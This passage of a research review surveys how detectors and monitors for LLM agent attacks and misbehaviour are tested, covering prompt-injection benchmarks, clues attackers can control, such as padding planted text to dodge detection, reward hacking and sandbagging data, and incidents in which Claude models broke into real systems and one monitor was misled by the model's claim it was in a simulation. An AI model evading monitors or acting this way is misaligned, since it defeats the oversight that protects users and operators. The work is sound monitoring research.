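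Abbasi and colleagues fixed most of this with dropout. During training, they replaced a fifth of the tool names with the unknown symbol, so the sequence model learned to work without them. Its AUROC with all tools known stayed about the same, at 0.943, and its AUROC with none known rose from 0.674 to 0.794. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. But the behaviour-only detector still ranked sessions better when every tool was new.

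The reversal also appeared when Abbasi and colleagues left a whole field and all its tools out of the training data. In all five fields, the regression without tool counts ranked sessions best, followed by the regression with them and then the sequence model. A similar test on a second benchmark did not consistently reproduce the result, so the size of the effect may depend on how completely the tools differ.

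Dropout doesn't solve the threshold problem. Another detector embeds the text of each step, so it can relate a new tool's name to names in its training data. It ranked sessions well in every left-out field, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of them, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two. Abbasi and colleagues tried resetting thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field to restore the earlier alarm rate. For the sequence model at a 2% attack rate, this cut recall to between 12% and 27%.

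### How testers divide the data

Testers usually choose their test data at random, which can hide the effect of new tools. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured this on RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test data. On such a split, a detector that used only tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of each result had an AUROC of 0.898. Its AUROC dropped to 0.640 when no task appeared in both parts. The AUROC of a detector that used embeddings of the arguments and results dropped less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

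Zavrak's explanation is that different tasks use different tools, so the detector had partly learned to recognise tasks instead of attacks. Results from AgentDrift, where all tasks in a field share the same tools, support this. Testing on tasks left out of training made no measurable difference there, and a detector based only on tool counts scored 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on new tasks. A new task may therefore be easy for a detector if the tools are familiar, so testers need to hold out whatever will be new in use to estimate how well the detector will do.

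Zavrak also tested whether complex models did better than simpler ones. On new tasks, the best neural network that treated a session as a graph of connected tool calls had an AUROC of 0.917. A logistic regression on pooled embeddings of the same text matched it, and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975. As with PCA on the industrial data, a simple method on good features did at least as well as the specialised ones.

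Even these scores may be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless ones came from eight, so a detector that reads text could partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak ruled this out for the tool names and lengths but not for the text.

### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

In their third experiment, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, in which five language models worked on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They also trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo runs to see whether its attacks were detectable at all.

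| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Sequence model | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Step embeddings | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Word frequencies | 0.52 | 0.996 |

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on the other benchmark. The word-frequency detector was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but useless when trained on one and tested on the other.

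Abbasi and colleagues traced this to how the benchmarks were made. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" occurs in 74% of harmless training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones, because each category has its own template. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases from the planted instructions occurs in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no session without an attack. A rule that checks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. Packet numbers similarly revealed the attacks in the 1999 DARPA data.

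An outsider can also control some of the clues that detectors use. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tend to have shorter tool results, and the detectors learned to rely on that. When Abbasi and colleagues padded the planted text with harmless content, the recall of the regression with tool counts fell from 77% to 3%. They changed only the recorded text and did not test whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent.

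AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor, did perform well on AgentDojo, even though Abbasi and colleagues did not train it on either benchmark. It is a prompt, released by Meta, for checking whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the tool results. AlignmentCheck's AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may somewhat overstate its performance.

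Its alarms would still be mostly false at a 2% attack rate:

| Model running the monitor | Benchmark | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |

Even the best of these results would give a precision of only 0.2% in the example deployment. The Claude version also flagged eight times as many harmless sessions on one benchmark as on the other, so an operator could not use either result to predict how it would perform on the company's own traffic.

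The experiment doesn't show why the trained detectors failed, because the two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks, the source of their sessions and their definition of a successful attack. Abbasi and colleagues also tested only one direction, from AgentDrift to AgentDojo. They consider it plausible that AlignmentCheck did better because it checks whether an action serves the user, which is closer to what makes a session harmful than its wording or length is, but they say their design can't prove this.

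### F1, coarse scores and timing

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts that covers prompt injection and decomposition attacks. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent.

Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10% rather than F1, because F1 depends on the share of harmful sessions, which the benchmark's makers choose. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% has an F1 of 0.88 if half the sessions are harmful, but 0.016 in the worked deployment.

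Some monitors can't meet even that limit, because their scores are too coarse. Unless a monitor stops raising alarms altogether, its false-positive rate can't go below the share of harmless sessions that get the top score. Suppose a monitor gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions gets a 10. Even with the threshold set at 10, the false-positive rate can't go below 0.1%. In the worked deployment, that is at least 100 false alarms a day for 10 harmful sessions.

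One monitor in the benchmark had a floor of 63% on prompt injections. METR found a related weakness in its own tests: models asked for a score from 0 to 10 rarely used the numbers in between. Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores for each session, which can separate some sessions that would otherwise tie. With an open model, a tester can also use the probability the model gives to its verdict instead of the number it writes.

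The benchmark also measures whether an alarm comes at the right time. It labels the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful and the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. An alarm counts as well timed only if it falls between these two points. In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and an alarm at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

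The table shows three monitors that use the same language model, Gemma 4.

| What the monitor judges | Recall on decomposition attacks | Well-timed first alarms on those attacks | AUROC on prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Suspicious passages that another call has extracted | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

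Measured by recall, the three look equally good on decomposition attacks, but at most half of the first alarms were well timed. Most of the others came too early, which is less serious than coming too late because an early alarm can still prevent the harm. But when Pramod and colleagues inspected some early alarms, they often found preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An operator who stopped agents for such steps would also stop many legitimate agents.

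As a further control, they wrote versions of the harmful sessions in which the agent refuses at the point where it would otherwise have begun to do harm. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions. Without such cases, a benchmark can't distinguish a monitor that recognises harmful behaviour from one that reacts to alarming requests.

All these results depend on synthetic data. A single Gemma model wrote the agent's part of every completed session and simulated the tools. Language models also labelled where harm began. When a different model relabelled 40 sessions, the two sets of labels matched on the exact message only 67.5% of the time.

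### Where harmful examples come from

Synthetic sessions are cheap to produce, and their makers know exactly where each one goes wrong. These sessions can show whether a monitor detects a pattern that somebody has already thought of, but they can also contain accidental clues about which ones are harmful. A tester can reduce these clues by matching the harmless sessions to the harmful ones. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* does this with 550 harmless sessions from Claude Opus 4.5, the model that produced the attacks. They cover the same 116 tasks, and each task appears as often as it does in the attacks, so a monitor can't use the model or the task to tell harmless sessions from attacks.

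Another way to test a monitor is to instruct an agent to misbehave and then hide the instruction from the monitor. This shows whether the monitor can catch actions that a real agent can carry out. But the agent often refers to its instructions, which can reveal them to the monitor. When METR edited such remarks out of its transcripts, it put the harmless transcripts through the same process so that the editing would not be a clue.

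Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that the way a tester produces instructed attacks can determine the test result. They ran every test on the same tasks with the same monitor, which OpenAI had formerly used. The monitor missed at most 0.5% of attacks when they used attack instructions from before the study, but up to 23% when they produced attacks in other ways and spent more effort improving them. Griffin and colleagues themselves made little progress for several weeks, and a tester who had stopped at the first result would have concluded that the monitor was excellent.

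Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the miss rate in use. Traces of the instructions can make attacks easier to catch, as when an agent mentions a "side task" that nobody appears to have given it. Griffin and colleagues also found traces that led the monitor to treat the agent's behaviour as acceptable. A developer can argue that the hardest attacks give a cautious estimate, but the more extreme the attacks are, the easier it is to dismiss a bad result as unrealistic. Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers need to argue explicitly why their test attacks are evidence about real misbehaviour, and that nobody yet has a convincing argument.

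Natural incidents avoid this difficulty because nobody told the agent to misbehave. Zhang points out that in real use, testers also don't have to worry that the agent behaved differently because it recognised a test. But natural cases are scarce. METR's collection of 10,919 transcripts has 103 natural examples of reward hacking, and METR looked for natural sandbagging and found none.

How people search for natural cases affects which ones they find. METR searched for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack", among other methods, and such searches favour agents that succeed suspiciously well or write about what they are doing. A detector's recall on those cases could therefore be higher than its recall on misbehaviour in general. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a search that compares groups of sessions to find actions that are unusually common in one of them, so it doesn't need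 examples of the misbehaviour in advance. It revealed that agents could recover the correct answers to a coding benchmark, Commit0, from the project's saved history. Such a search can add new kinds of cheating to a test set, although it will miss any that aren't unusually common in one group.

Real incidents can expose weaknesses that designed tests miss. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises, because the exercises had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Its pre-release tests had not revealed this behavior, because none of them combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was a simulation with a task that had no permitted solution.

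Anthropic then ran its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in most depth. Auto mode would have blocked two. New monitors that read the agent's reasoning after the session caught two but missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim as true. According to Griffin and colleagues, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in that incident when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. They know of no published test attack that had produced this kind of reasoning.

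Anthropic's security classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they triggered near the start of each session, probably in response to instructions describing an attack exercise. Anthropic also doesn't use the classifiers in such exercises, because they flag too much. Three incidents can reveal a particular weakness in a monitor, but they can't establish its recall, and measuring false alarms would require harmless exercises for comparison.

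### Combining the sources

Each source has different weaknesses, so using several makes sense, but a single score for the mixture can mislead. Suppose one data set has 90 harmful and 10 harmless sessions, and another has 10 harmful and 90 harmless. A monitor scores every session in the first data set near 80 and every session in the second near 20, with only random variation within each. Its AUROC is 0.5 on either data set but 0.90 on the two combined, because its scores only distinguish one data set from the other.

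*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results for each source as well as the total. It puts eleven public data sets on reward hacking into one format that records whether each case arose naturally or was elicited by a researcher, and who or what verified the label. On six of these data sets, the best language model had a pooled AUROC of 0.962. But at the same threshold, the four strongest models with complete results caught 25 to 28 percentage points less of the reward hacking in long sessions with tools than in the other data. These sessions most resemble the activity an agent monitor has to read, but they differ from the other data in more than length, so the gap has no single explanation.

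### A better test

Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations for anyone who tests a detector:

- Report AUROC together with precision at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, both at a fixed threshold and averaged over thresholds.
- State which harmless sessions the test contains, and give the false-positive rate for each kind and the recall for each kind of attack.
- Report tool coverage, and include a test in which many tools are new.
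- Fix thresholds without using the test data, and use dropout in training if new tools may appear.
- Include a simple detector that reads the text, and vary any clue that an attacker controls.
- When testing on a second benchmark, also train a detector on it, to find out whether its attacks are detectable.
- Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using their own rule for raising an alarm.

These recommendations leave out the order of events, both between sessions and within them. An operator could account for it by freezing the monitor, its threshold and its reference data on a chosen date and testing only on later sessions. The harmful and harmless examples should come from the same period, as Pendlebury and colleagues advised for malware.

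To measure false alarms in the worked deployment, the operator could run the monitor on a full day's 100,000 sessions and have reviewers check only the flagged ones, since no other session can be a false alarm. The review is needed because sessions assumed to be harmless may not be. METR estimates that 6% of its unreviewed "harmless" transcripts are mislabelled, and if those contain misbehaviour, a perfect monitor would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. If the reviewers found 8 false alarms in the 100,000 sessions, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 0.003% to 0.016%. The operator could repeat the count for sessions that use tools introduced after the cutoff date.

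A day of traffic contains too few harmful sessions to measure recall, so examples have to come from other sources. The operator should measure recall separately on natural, instructed and synthetic cases, and on attacks by a team that knows how the monitor works. With 100 examples of each kind, a measured recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. The operator can then combine each recall with the false-positive rate to calculate precision at several base rates, such as 2%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

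The operator should run the same sessions through a few very simple detectors, such as one that counts words and one that uses only the number of steps. If counting words separates harmful from harmless sessions almost perfectly, the sessions probably contain an accidental clue, and the operator should replace them before trusting any other result.

For every harmful session, the test should also record when the harm became irreversible. Suppose two monitors have the same false-positive rate and produce these results on 100 harmful sessions:

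| Monitor | Flagged before the harm was irreversible | Flagged afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 35 |

Monitor A has a recall of 80% and monitor B has 65%, but an operator who can stop an agent as soon as the alarm sounds would prevent twice as much harm with B. A is better for reviews after the fact. An average delay leaves out missed sessions, so the operator should instead plot the share of all harmful sessions that have been flagged by each step, which shows both recall and delay.
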